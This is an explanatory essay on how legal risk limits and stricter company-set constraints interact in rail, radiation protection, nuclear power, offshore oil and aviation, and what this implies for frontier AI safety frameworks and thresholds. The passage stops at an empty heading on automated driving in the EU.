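# Legal limits and company-set constraints on the risk of deploying AI

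## What are the two thresholds, and why have both?

Many hazardous activities have two risk thresholds. The law sets one that nobody may exceed, and the firm running the activity sets another for itself, which is usually stricter. Developers of advanced AI now set their own thresholds, but they face no legal threshold for risk in most places.

Alcohol on British railways is about the simplest case of a legal limit paired with a stricter company limit. Under the *Transport and Works Act 1992* (1992), a train driver, guard, signalman or track maintenance worker commits an offence by working with more than a prescribed proportion of alcohol in the body. While the bill was before Parliament, Roger Freeman, then a transport minister, gave the blood limit in Hansard (1992) as 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, the same as the drink-drive limit in England and Wales. Network Rail, which runs most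 of Britain's track and signals, sets its own limit at 29 milligrams. A worker can therefore drive to work legally and fail the company's test on arrival, and Network Rail asks managers to raise this with their teams.

A worker with a reading above 80 milligrams has committed a crime. A reading between 29 and 80 is not an offence in itself, although working while unfit through drink is an offence at any reading. For readings in this range, Network Rail's *Drugs and alcohol standard update* lists disciplinary action and the five-year loss of the certificate that lets a person work on the track.

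The 80-milligram figure is a *statutory limit*, a ceiling that a law or regulator sets on risk, or on a measurable stand-in for risk, and that no operator may exceed. Blood alcohol is a stand-in for the chance of an accident. The *operator* is the firm that runs the hazardous activity. Here that is Network Rail; for AI it is the developer of a system or the organisation that deploys it. The 29-milligram figure is an *internal constraint*, a threshold that an operator sets for its own activity, normally stricter than the statutory limit where one exists. The *margin* is the difference between the two figures, here 51 milligrams, so the constraint is a little over a third of the limit.

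### What the limit does

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, explained the reasoning behind legal limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). A limit rests on the equity claim that every person has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so nobody may expose them to risk above some level, however large the benefits to others. Weighing costs against benefits sets no such limit, because large enough benefits could be used to justify almost any danger to the few people who bore it.

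HSE divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. People accept tolerable risks for their benefits, on the understanding that someone is controlling them properly, and treat broadly acceptable risks as trivial in daily life. For the risk of death, HSE puts the upper boundary of the tolerable region at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It puts the lower boundary at 1 in a million a year for both groups. HSE offers these figures as guidelines to apply with common sense, and they are not themselves statutory limits.

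HSE observed that the upper figures "rarely bite". The death rate in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), and about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying. Both rates are less than a tenth of the boundary for workers, though they are averages over whole industries and some people could be at much higher risk. Part of HSE's explanation is that the boundaries came from the activities that are hardest to control.

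The same thing happened with hazardous chemicals. Under the rules that HSE described in 2001, the maximum exposure limit for a substance was the level that was reasonably practicable in the kind of work where control was most difficult. Such a limit has to be achievable for the worst-placed operators, so it is loose for nearly everyone else. This is probably the best reason for having a second threshold.

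### What the constraint does

An operator can fit a constraint to its own plant and staff, and the people doing the work can apply it directly when they have to make a decision. For example, a supervisor with an alcohol test result of 40 milligrams does not have to weigh the worker's tolerance for drink against the cost of a cancelled shift.

A stricter internal limit also warns a company of problems while it can still act. Network Rail updated its alcohol and drugs standard partly because failures in its random tests had risen, and were even higher among its contractors. If it had counted only workers over the statutory alcohol limit, it would have had fewer cases to learn from, and each would already have been a crime. The company also said it updated the standard to keep complying with the 1992 Act, so the internal rule serves partly to help it stay within the law.

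Finally, a constraint can push risk below what the law demands, but the operator that chose the figure can usually change it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for its own staff, says that an employer whose standard is stricter than accepted good practice may relax it to the accepted level. Inspectors should not enforce the stricter standard on anyone until HSE has evaluated it and recognised it as good practice.

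### The duty between them

That accepted level comes from a duty known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable" (radiation protection has its own version, ALARA). The operator must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The chemical rules of 2001 combined this duty with a limit. Exposure could not exceed the maximum, and the employer had to bring it as far below the maximum as was reasonably practicable.

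The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a mine roadway. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If C is the cost of a safety measure and B is the value of the harm it would prevent, ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours the measure when B is greater than C. ALARP requires the measure unless C is greater than k × B, where k is some number above 1. If k were 3, a value chosen only for illustration, an operator would have to spend up to £3 million to prevent £1 million of harm.

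HSE has never fixed a formula for k. It holds that k should rise with the size of the risk, and that an operator's inability to afford a measure does not count. HSE gives two clear-cut examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. In most real cases, inspectors compare what the operator does with recognised good practice instead of doing the calculation. If a technology is too new to have established good practice, the operator has to compare the risk with the sacrifice directly. As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of the three-region framework.

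ALARP requires an operator to keep reducing risk up to a certain point, but it doesn't set that point as a number. An operator can work out the figure for its own site and give it to staff to work to. The figure is then an internal constraint backed by a legal duty. Any constraint stricter than ALARP requires is voluntary.

### Compute, capability and risk

There are several kinds of AI thresholds, some more directly tied than others to the harm that people want to prevent. Definitions vary, but those below largely follow *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts on 98 statements in autumn 2024.

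A *compute threshold* is a set amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. A developer whose model exceeds it normally has extra duties, including assessing and reducing severe risks. The threshold selects models for scrutiny but doesn't cap anything, so the developer may still finish the model and sell it.

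There are good reasons not to treat the compute threshold as a cap. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable. But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and many large models may be harmless. The Forum therefore sees compute as an initial filter at best. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but Schuett and colleagues also surveyed experts from government, universities, civil society and business, who widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk.

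A *capability threshold* is a statement of what a model can do, used as a stand-in for risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. As quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Crossing the threshold therefore blocks release only until the safeguards are good enough. The actual limit is on the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and the quoted passage gives no number for it. Schuett and colleagues use a separate term, *red line*, for a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards, though they note that neither term has a settled usage.

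A *risk threshold* specifies a likelihood and a severity of harm, and it comes closest to what HSE means by a limit. The usual example comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier AI lacks a comparable basis for setting such a number, because there are few past incidents to count and the systems are so general in purpose that nobody can list all the ways they might fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's account of specialist talks at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, reports that some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The objection has some force, since it shows that an industry can start the discussion before the data are in, but it doesn't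 show that the first thresholds will be sound.

In principle, risk thresholds and capability thresholds work together. A developer decides how much risk it would tolerate, works out which capabilities would take a model past that point, and tests for them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better indicator of danger than compute. Several participants in Paris doubted how well anyone can yet translate risk into capabilities. If the translation is poor, a developer may stay below its capability threshold while the risk is higher than it would have accepted.

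### What the companies promised in Seoul

These developers build *frontier AI*, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. In September 2023 some of them began to publish *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer states its thresholds for severe risk and what it will do when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies jointly pledged to publish such frameworks. AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai.

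Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to check how close its models had come to them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories could define thresholds by capability, by estimated risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. By December 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had counted four more signatories and twelve published frameworks, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

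In HSE's scheme, "intolerable" marks the top region of risk, and a public authority sets the boundary of that region after consultation, on behalf of the people at risk. In Seoul, the companies agreed in a voluntary document to set that boundary themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations at the same summit had also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. That agreement is still far from a limit, so for now the internal constraint has to serve as the limit too.

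### Four arrangements

Limits and constraints can combine in four ways.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the figure | Who acts on a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only | The legislature or a regulator | The state | A private motorist in England and Wales, with an 80 mg limit and no employer's rule |
| Constraint only | The operator | The operator itself | A developer that signed in Seoul and works where no law covers its thresholds |
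| Constraint under a limit | The state for the limit, the operator for the constraint | The state above the limit, the operator below it | Alcohol at Network Rail |
| Constraint made binding by law | The operator | The state | A large AI developer in California |

California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A developer that breaks its own rule can then be in breach of the law, although the law does not specify how strict the rule should be. HSE does nearly the opposite. It does not enforce the stricter constraints a firm sets for itself, and does not need to, because legal limits and the ALARP duty still bind a firm that relaxes them. If a state enforces a developer's own constraint without setting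 a legal limit above it, the state can hold the developer to its promise, but may also give it a reason to promise less.

For AI, it therefore matters a lot who sets each threshold and how far apart they are. Should a regulator review the developer's own threshold, or only check that one exists? What should happen when a developer crosses that threshold? And how much can an internal constraint achieve where there is no statutory limit?

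## How do radiation protection and nuclear power divide them?

Radiation protection is the clearest case of a limit and a constraint being used together. The legal limit caps one person's total dose from all regulated sources. The dose constraint is a lower figure that caps the planned dose from a single source. Both figures follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity. ICRP has no legal powers, but virtually all national rules on radiation draw on its recommendations. Publication 103 (2007) is the latest full set.

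### The dose limit and the dose constraint

ICRP states its main figures in millisieverts (mSv) of *effective dose*. This measure weights radiation by its type and by the organs it reaches, so people can add up doses from different sources.

ICRP recommends a limit for workers of 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. These limits apply only to planned exposure, and not to patients, whose treatment they might compromise, or to informed volunteers saving lives in an emergency. National regulators write the limits into law, and exceeding one breaks regulations in most countries, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*.

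A constraint applies earlier, before a plant opens or a job begins. The planners choose a dose from that source that nobody should be expected to exceed, and they discard any design or work plan that would exceed it. Meeting the constraint is not enough, because they must then look for the best of the remaining plans, which may give doses far below it. ICRP calls this search *optimisation*, and it is the ALARA duty in practice.

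ICRP's constraint for workers is at most 20 mSv a year. For the public it is below 1 mSv a year, and at most 0.3 mSv for radioactive waste disposal. ICRP also says that a constraint will always be lower than the limit, which seems slightly inconsistent with its range for workers, because the limit for workers is also 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years.

ICRP introduced constraints in 1990 because it worried that doses could be shared unfairly. Suppose a repair beside a reactor could be done by one experienced fitter, who would receive 18 mSv, or by three less experienced fitters, who would work more slowly and receive 8 mSv each. The first plan gives the lower total dose, 18 mSv against 24 mSv, and a cost-benefit analysis might well favour it. A constraint of 10 mSv per person rules it out, because one person would bear too much of the dose.

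Constraints also address exposure from several sources. A person who lives near three sites could receive an acceptable dose from each and still exceed the total limit of 1 mSv. If each site keeps its contribution to 0.3 mSv, the total stays under the limit. ICRP concedes that this reasoning is approximate, since it is rarely possible to assess a person's total dose. ICRP presumes that one source will usually dominate.

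ICRP says explicitly that a dose constraint is not a boundary between safe and dangerous. If an operator exceeds it, ICRP advises checking whether protection was as good as it reasonably could be, whether the constraint was the right figure, and whether further steps would help.

### Who sets the constraint in European law

The EU (2013) included constraints in Article 6 of Directive 2013/59/Euratom, its basic safety standards for radiation. Member states must ensure that constraints for use in planning are set "where appropriate" and that each covers a defined period.

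For workers, the operator (the "undertaking" in the Directive) sets the constraint as an operational tool, under the general supervision of the competent authority. If the workers belong to an outside contractor, their employer and the operator set it together. For the public, the constraint applies to the dose people receive from the planned operation of a particular source. The authority must ensure that these constraints are consistent with the limit on the total dose to the same person from all authorised practices. In medicine, constraints protect only carers and research volunteers.

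The Directive therefore gives the authority a much larger role in protecting the public than in protecting workers. The main reason is probably that a nuclear plant's operator can measure its workers' doses and knows from experience what a well-run job should involve. ICRP expects large, established organisations to set their own constraints for this reason, and smaller ones to need help from regulators or expert bodies.

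Members of the public don't wear dosimeters, so analysts have to estimate their doses from where they live, what they eat and how they spend their time. An operator can do this for its own releases, but it cannot see or control what a neighbouring site releases. Only an authority that licenses both sites can check the combined dose.

Workers usually benefit from the activity that exposes them, and they receive training and monitoring. People living nearby may get little or no individual benefit, which is why ICRP puts their constraints in its lowest band. It would be hard to justify letting the company alone set the constraint for them.

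ICRP also argues for leaving some decisions to operators because detailed rules on how to run an operation shift part of the responsibility to the regulator in practice and, over time, reduce the operator's incentive to improve. This supports letting the operator set the workers' constraint, though less strongly where the operator has little experience to draw on.

### What regulators and employers did

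Before the 2013 Directive, European law did not settle who should set the constraint for workers, and national practice varied widely. In 2010, a network of European radiation regulators surveyed 13 countries about constraints for workers outside the nuclear industry. Fennell reported in the European ALARA Network's *Newsletter 30* that nine countries used the term explicitly in their legislation and two more had the concept without the term. Only eight said they routinely used constraints for these workers.

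Regulators were responsible for setting the figure in Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Luxembourg, Sweden and Switzerland, and employers were responsible in France and the UK. Greece, Slovenia and Spain divided the task in various ways, while Germany and Norway had no such constraint. Regulators with the power to set a figure did not always do so, and Luxembourg did not use constraints in practice.

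The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) included the full survey in a wider study of regulators and power plants. NEA's *Dose constraints* (2011) shows how much the same word could cover:

- In Ireland, the regulator set a constraint of 1 mSv a year for the design of any new facility. Once the facility opened, the constraint was no longer enforceable. The licence instead required an investigation if any practice gave a worker 2 mSv or more in 16 weeks.
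- In France, the employer's radiation protection officer set "dose objectives" for each set of tasks. The regulator reviewed the figures when it authorised the work and again at inspections.
- In Spain, the regulator and the facility's own expert agreed figures for industrial radiography. The figures went into the operating manual, and a facility that exceeded them could face penalties.

Outside Europe, Canada required a nuclear operator's licence to include action levels. An operator that reached one had to investigate, restore control and notify the regulator. Japan considered constraints and rejected them. In January 2011, a committee of the government's Radiation Council concluded that uniform constraints would interfere with large plants' own flexible controls and were unnecessary for small facilities.

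The UK left the decision to the employer. Under the Ionising Radiations Regulations 1999, which were in force when NEA did its study, the employer used a constraint to compare designs or work plans where appropriate. HSE guidance suggested that a constraint would usually be appropriate for work giving people a few millisieverts a year, so most hospital radiology and university research did not need one. Once work had begun, the employer had to investigate when a worker's dose passed 15 mSv in a calendar year, or any lower level set in its local rules. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, which now set the statutory dose limits, kept both the constraint and the investigation level. A British employer may therefore work with three figures: a constraint for planning, an investigation level of 15 mSv or less, and the limit of 20 mSv.

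### The figures that plants chose

Nuclear plants had company-set dose levels whether or not the law required constraints. The table gives some of the annual figures for workers that NEA reported in 2011.

| Operator or plant | Legal limit | Company's own figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B, UK | 20 mSv | 10 mSv |
| Leibstadt, Switzerland | 20 mSv | 10 mSv for plant staff |
| Krško, Slovenia | 20 mSv | 10 mSv for the most exposed category of workers, unless authorised |
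| Ringhals, Sweden | 50 mSv, and 100 mSv over five years | 10 mSv |
| Tokyo Electric Power, Japan | 50 mSv, and 100 mSv over five years | 18 mSv, and 80 mSv over five years |
| Exelon, United States | 50 mSv | 20 mSv, unless authorised |

Exelon required more senior approval as doses approached the legal limit of 50 mSv. A supervisor and the radiation protection manager could approve a dose between 20 and 30 mSv, a site vice-president could approve up to 40, and only an executive vice-president could approve up to 50. Another American operator, PPL Susquehanna, had a similar system but said that it would be very unlikely to approve anything above 40 mSv.

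Krško also had a constraint between its station limit and the legal limit. The plant proposed 15 mSv for external radiation, and the regulator authorised it. If a worker's dose exceeded this constraint, the plant had to inform the regulator and take corrective action.

EDF, which runs France's reactors, controlled the whole distribution of workers' doses. It aimed to have fewer than 420 of roughly 42,000 workers above 10 mSv over any twelve months, and fewer than 55 above 14 mSv. It lowered these goals by about 5 to 10% each year. Contractors could apply their own values, up to 16 mSv.

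The US Department of Energy is unusual in both owning defence, research and clean-up sites and writing their radiation rules. In 2011 the legal limit on a worker's dose was 50 mSv a year, but the department also had an administrative control level of 20 mSv, which a worker could exceed only with management approval. It also required new facilities to be designed to keep workers' doses to 10 mSv a year.

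Few of these figures are constraints in ICRP's strict sense. NEA found that many plants used them to control doses during daily work and to stay clear of the legal limit, but had no explicit duty to keep optimising below them. They are still internal constraints, and they seem to have been useful. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not require constraints for workers, but companies voluntarily worked to a figure equal to the annual average that ICRP recommends as a legal limit.

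### The worry about a second limit

Some nuclear operators feared that a constraint would become a second, lower legal limit. ICRP had tried to prevent this by stating that nobody should use or understand constraints as "prescriptive regulatory limits". But it acknowledged that in many languages the word "constraint" suggests a rigid limit.

NEA illustrated the problem with a regulator that applies one dose figure to both a facility's plans and its operation, and penalises any excess. The penalty makes the planning figure a limit, even if the facility had a good reason for the higher dose, such as an unforeseen repair. A related fear was that a constraint would become a new "standard of care", which an injured worker could cite in court as the protection that a reasonable employer owed.

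There were already grounds for this worry. Spain could impose penalties, and the Swedish regulator treated some of its constraints as limits in practice. Fennell also found regulators using constraints to review doses workers had already received, although European law at the time defined constraints as planning tools. He thought the resulting changes to working practices were often beneficial, so the objection is more to the use of the word "constraint" than to reviewing past doses.

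Focusing too hard on one figure can also increase risk elsewhere. A plant has to manage heat stress, industrial accidents and reactor safety as well as radiation. Letting a skilled worker receive a higher dose may sometimes be better than giving the job to several people who would do it less well. NEA nonetheless advised against exceeding a constraint solely to lower the collective dose, which would defeat the constraint's purpose.

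The NEA's solution was to treat exceeding a constraint as a reason to investigate and correct the work, rather than an automatic violation. The regulator could then judge whether the operator had responded quickly and well enough. This also gives companies less reason to set their constraints too loosely.

### Safety levels for British reactors

Everything so far concerns doses from planned work. A reactor that has run for decades without a serious release can still have a small chance of a severe accident, which dosimeters can't measure. Operators of complex plants estimate that chance with probabilistic safety analysis, which identifies the combinations of failures that could cause a release and calculates how likely they are.

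The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, compares such estimates with two sets of figures. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, builds on the three regions of risk that HSE defined. The *basic safety level* separates unacceptable from tolerable risk. The *regulatory focus level*, which earlier guidance called the *basic safety objective*, separates tolerable from broadly acceptable risk.

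The basic safety level for any individual's risk of dying from radiation in an accident is 1 in 10,000 a year, and the regulatory focus level is 1 in a million. The figures for an accident that kills 100 people or more, immediately or eventually, are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. ONR also has a sliding scale for accidents that expose people off the site. At the basic safety level, a facility could have an accident giving someone between 0.1 and 1 mSv at most once a year, and one giving more than 1,000 mSv at most once in 10,000 years. The regulatory focus level is 100 times stricter at every step.

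None of these accident figures is a legal limit. ONR writes that its risk framework has "no legal status" and exists to direct inspectors' attention. The legal requirements are the dose limits in the 2017 Regulations, the ALARP duty and the conditions of the site licence. The guidance used to be less clear about this. *The new safety assessment principles*, an account by the consultancy Risktec of the edition that inspectors presented to the industry in January 2007, describes how the "Basic Safety Limit" became the "Basic Safety Level". From then on, every criterion was a target to meet as far as reasonably practicable, unless the text expressly called it a legal limit.

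The two kinds of figure can coincide. In the 2014 edition, the basic safety level for the annual dose to radiation workers was the legal limit of 20 mSv, and the objective was 1 mSv. Exceeding the limit would be an offence, but an operator that missed the objective would only face questions about what more it could reasonably do.

An old plant whose accident risk exceeds a basic safety level may keep running only if the operator can show that nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term. Inspectors should also seek a plan to reduce the risk as soon as is reasonably practicable, and otherwise consider shutting the plant down or restricting its work. If the risk is below the regulatory focus level, inspectors only check that the estimate is credible. ONR warns against treating that level as a target.

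Operators are also supposed to have their own risk criteria, which may match ONR's but don't have to. The operator writes and owns the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the plant is safe enough for its stated use. The case must identify the limits and conditions that safe operation requires. ONR grants the licence and judges whether the case is adequate.

ONR guards against operators making their numbers look better than they are. An annual average can hide a dangerous week, so an operator must not justify a period of higher risk by averaging alone. It also must not rely only on the period being short, and inspectors should be wary if it keeps extending the deadline.

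### Layers of limits for American reactors

American reactors have several layers of limits, all legally binding. An NRC rule, 10 CFR 50.36, requires a reactor's operating licence to include *technical specifications*, which set the values and conditions within which the operator must run the plant.

*Safety limits* apply to physical variables, such as coolant pressure, and protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's authorisation.

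The protective settings, formally *limiting safety system settings*, are the values that trigger automatic equipment. If a variable has a safety limit, the operator must choose a setting that lets the equipment correct the problem before the reactor reaches that limit. The margin between the setting and the limit allows for the equipment's response time and for instrument error.

Operating conditions, or *limiting conditions for operation*, are the minimum equipment and performance the plant needs to run safely, such as the number of working emergency pumps. If the operator cannot meet one, it must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy the specifications allow.

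The operator derives all of these from its own safety analysis and proposes them when it applies for a licence. The NRC reviews and approves them, and the operator then needs a licence amendment to change them. The operator can add tighter administrative limits without NRC approval. California's law on AI also makes a developer's own thresholds binding, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's approval, which stops a nuclear operator from setting limits that are too easy to meet.

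### A measurable dose and an agreed risk

The arrangement for radiation depends on converting dose into risk. NEA's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011) reports that in 1990 ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at 4% per sievert (1,000 mSv) for workers and 5% for a population of all ages. A worker who receives 20 mSv in a year therefore takes on a risk of 0.02 × 0.04, or about 1 in 1,250, of eventually dying from a cancer caused by that dose. For a member of the public who receives the limit of 1 mSv, the risk is 1 in 20,000. Both are just inside HSE's upper boundaries for tolerable risk, which are 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, although a radiation-induced cancer may take decades to appear.

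These estimates have changed a lot. In 1977, ICRP put the risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert. By the late 1980s, more solid tumours had appeared among Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs, and the data fitted a model in which radiation multiplies a person's natural cancer risk, which rises steeply with age. The new estimate for workers raised the estimated risk from a dose of 50 mSv a year from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, twice what HSE would tolerate.

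ICRP responded by cutting its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20. The United States had just finished a long revision of its own rules and did not adopt the change, so its plants still had a legal limit of 50 mSv in 2011. The companies' guideline of 20 mSv made up for much of the difference. Companies can therefore adjust an internal constraint to new evidence when the law is slow to change, provided people agree on what the evidence means.

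This kind of agreement is much harder to find for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz lists disagreement about the risks among the differences between AI and nuclear technology that critics raise, but argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

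AI regulators probably could not copy the dose limit directly, because AI has no unit like the millisievert for adding the risk from one company's model to the risk from another's. Yet most people exposed to these models, like the public near several nuclear sites, face risks from many sources at once, and no single developer can work out the total. European radiation law makes an authority responsible for working it out, but an AI regulator would first need a measure of risk that can be added across developers.

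## What happens when operators write their own risk criteria?

A nuclear operator chooses its own dose constraints, but under a limit set by someone else. In offshore oil, aviation and automated driving, operators also write some of the criteria for whether a risk is acceptable. How well this works depends mostly on which powers the regulator keeps.

### Offshore oil in Norway

The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, regulates safety on Norway's oil and gas platforms. *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, part of Havtil's Management Regulations, requires operators and the firms that run mobile rigs to set their own *acceptance criteria*. These are upper limits on the risk they will accept of a major accident, such as a large spill, fire or explosion. Companies must set criteria for the people on board, including any groups at particular risk,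 and for the loss of main safety functions, acute pollution and damage to third parties. They then compare the results of their risk analyses with these criteria.

Section 9 contains no figures, so two companies could accept different risks of death for the same kind of work. Havtil only asks operators in the same area to cooperate on the principles, so that their criteria are comparable and can support joint emergency plans.

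Havtil does set a numerical limit for the main safety functions, which keep people alive during an accident, for example by keeping the structure standing and an escape route open until everyone has left. Under *§ 11 Loads, load effects and resistance* of Havtil's Facilities Regulations, an accidental or environmental load, such as an explosion or a storm, must not cause the loss of a main safety function if the load's annual likelihood is 1 in 10,000 or more. If an operator expects a fire of a certain severity once in 5,000 years, for instance, it must design the platform so that the escape route survives that fire.

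This figure applies to each load separately and does not cap the total risk. If a platform faced five independent kinds of accident, each just rarer than 1 in 10,000 a year and each able to block the escape route, the chance of at least one happening would be close to 1 in 2,000 a year. The operator also estimates the likelihoods itself, much as large banks calculate some of their own risk figures.

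A company that writes its own risk criteria still cannot use a risk calculation to set aside a specific legal requirement. It must also always consider reducing risk further, even when its analysis shows that it already meets those criteria.

Neither rule prevents a company from doing the risk analysis first and then choosing a criterion that the result already meets. Section 9 does not require Havtil to approve the criteria. A company needs Havtil's consent before major activities such as production, and Havtil can raise questions then, but its consent does not mean it has judged each criterion strict enough. The Norwegian system is demanding in other ways. Mobile rigs also need an acknowledgement of compliance, in which Havtil expresses confidence that the rig can work within the rules. The *AOC handbook* (2024) warns that it takes extensive work to bring a rig built for other waters up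 to the required level.

Terje Aven and Jan Erik Vinnem, two Norwegian risk researchers, criticised the criteria in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry* (2005). They argued that criteria fixed in advance shift attention from finding the best solution to passing the test, and that companies could manage risk without them. Their objection would apply even to a strict criterion. Economists have developed another objection, that an industry will choose laxer criteria than society would want.

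### The safety case in British waters

Britain gives its offshore regulator more control. After an explosion and fire killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, Britain barred anyone from operating an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator now decide together whether to accept it. The operator writes the case and must show that it has identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as the law requires, including under the ALARP duty.

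A British operator can choose its own criteria, but HSE compares the safety case with HSE's boundary for workers, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year. Once HSE accepts the case, the operator must follow the arrangements in it or face possible prosecution by HSE. The operator must also review the whole case at least every five years. As with the technical specifications of an American reactor, the operator proposes the rules and the regulator's acceptance makes them binding.

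Acceptance is only useful if both sides take the argument seriously. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it should have caught, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than 30 years was safe anyway, and so treated the case as paperwork. An offshore operator with a long accident-free record could make the same mistake.

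### The billion-hour figure in aviation

Regulators, not manufacturers, set aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, or 10^-9, for a catastrophic failure. American and European rules for large aircraft require only that such a failure be "extremely improbable", and the number comes from the regulators' guidance. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

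The figure came from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives one system-related accident per 10 million hours, and regulators did not want new designs to do worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally:

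10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour for each failure.

The regulators acknowledged that the number 100 was arbitrary, but it has lasted, probably because engineers can work with it. They know how often a valve or a computer fails, and can combine those rates to estimate the chance of losing a whole system.

The manufacturer does this analysis and first decides how severe each failure would be. A catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, but one classed as "major" may happen up to once in 100,000. The authority reviews the analysis but can delegate much of the review to the manufacturer's own staff.

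The regulator's strict figure for catastrophic failures did not protect people on the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing had put a failure involved in two crashes in a lower category. The aircraft's MCAS software could push its nose down automatically. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

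### Targets that airlines set

The billion-hour figure covers aircraft design. An airline's daily operations come under Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, the safety management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Annex 19 requires airlines and other aviation firms to run a safety management system and to choose their own safety performance indicators and targets. An airline might aim for fewer than three unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. The airline proposes the targets, and national authorities must find the system acceptable and oversee it.

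Unlike the certification figure, a *safety performance target* is one the airline can revise every year, and missing it is normally a reason to investigate, not an offence. The target usually concerns minor events that could lead to an accident, because most airlines have too few fatal accidents to learn anything from the annual number.

These targets depend on people reporting what went wrong. If crews stop reporting mistakes, an airline may appear to meet its target while its flying gets worse. Like a Norwegian oil company, an airline can also choose a target it already meets. A target that is too easy has less serious consequences in aviation because certification rules, pilot licensing and limits on working hours still apply.

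### Fatigue limits

In aviation, an operator can replace the legal limits on working hours with its own. In the United States, two pilots on a passenger flight may fly for at most eight or nine hours, depending on when their duty starts. Such limits are easy to enforce but fit some schedules badly. A nine-hour daytime flight after a good night's sleep may be less tiring than a six-hour flight through the night.

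ICAO's rules let a national authority approve an airline's *fatigue risk management system*. The airline collects data on its pilots' sleep and alertness, often with sleep diaries, wrist monitors and reaction tests. It uses the data to propose its own maximum hours and minimum rest periods. The authority may approve them only if the system is at least as safe as the ordinary limits.

The authority must also require stricter values if the data show that the approved hours are too long or the rest too short. It can allow looser values only after evaluating a justification based on the airline's experience and fatigue data. This is probably the best protection against lax criteria in any of the three industries, because the airline has to provide evidence before it can relax anything and the ordinary limit remains as a benchmark.

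The main difficulty is that the airline collects most of the evidence, and pilots may hesitate to report fatigue if they think they will lose pay or flights for doing so. Judging whether two schedules are equally safe also takes more expertise than checking whether a pilot has flown for more than nine hours.

### Automated driving in the European Union

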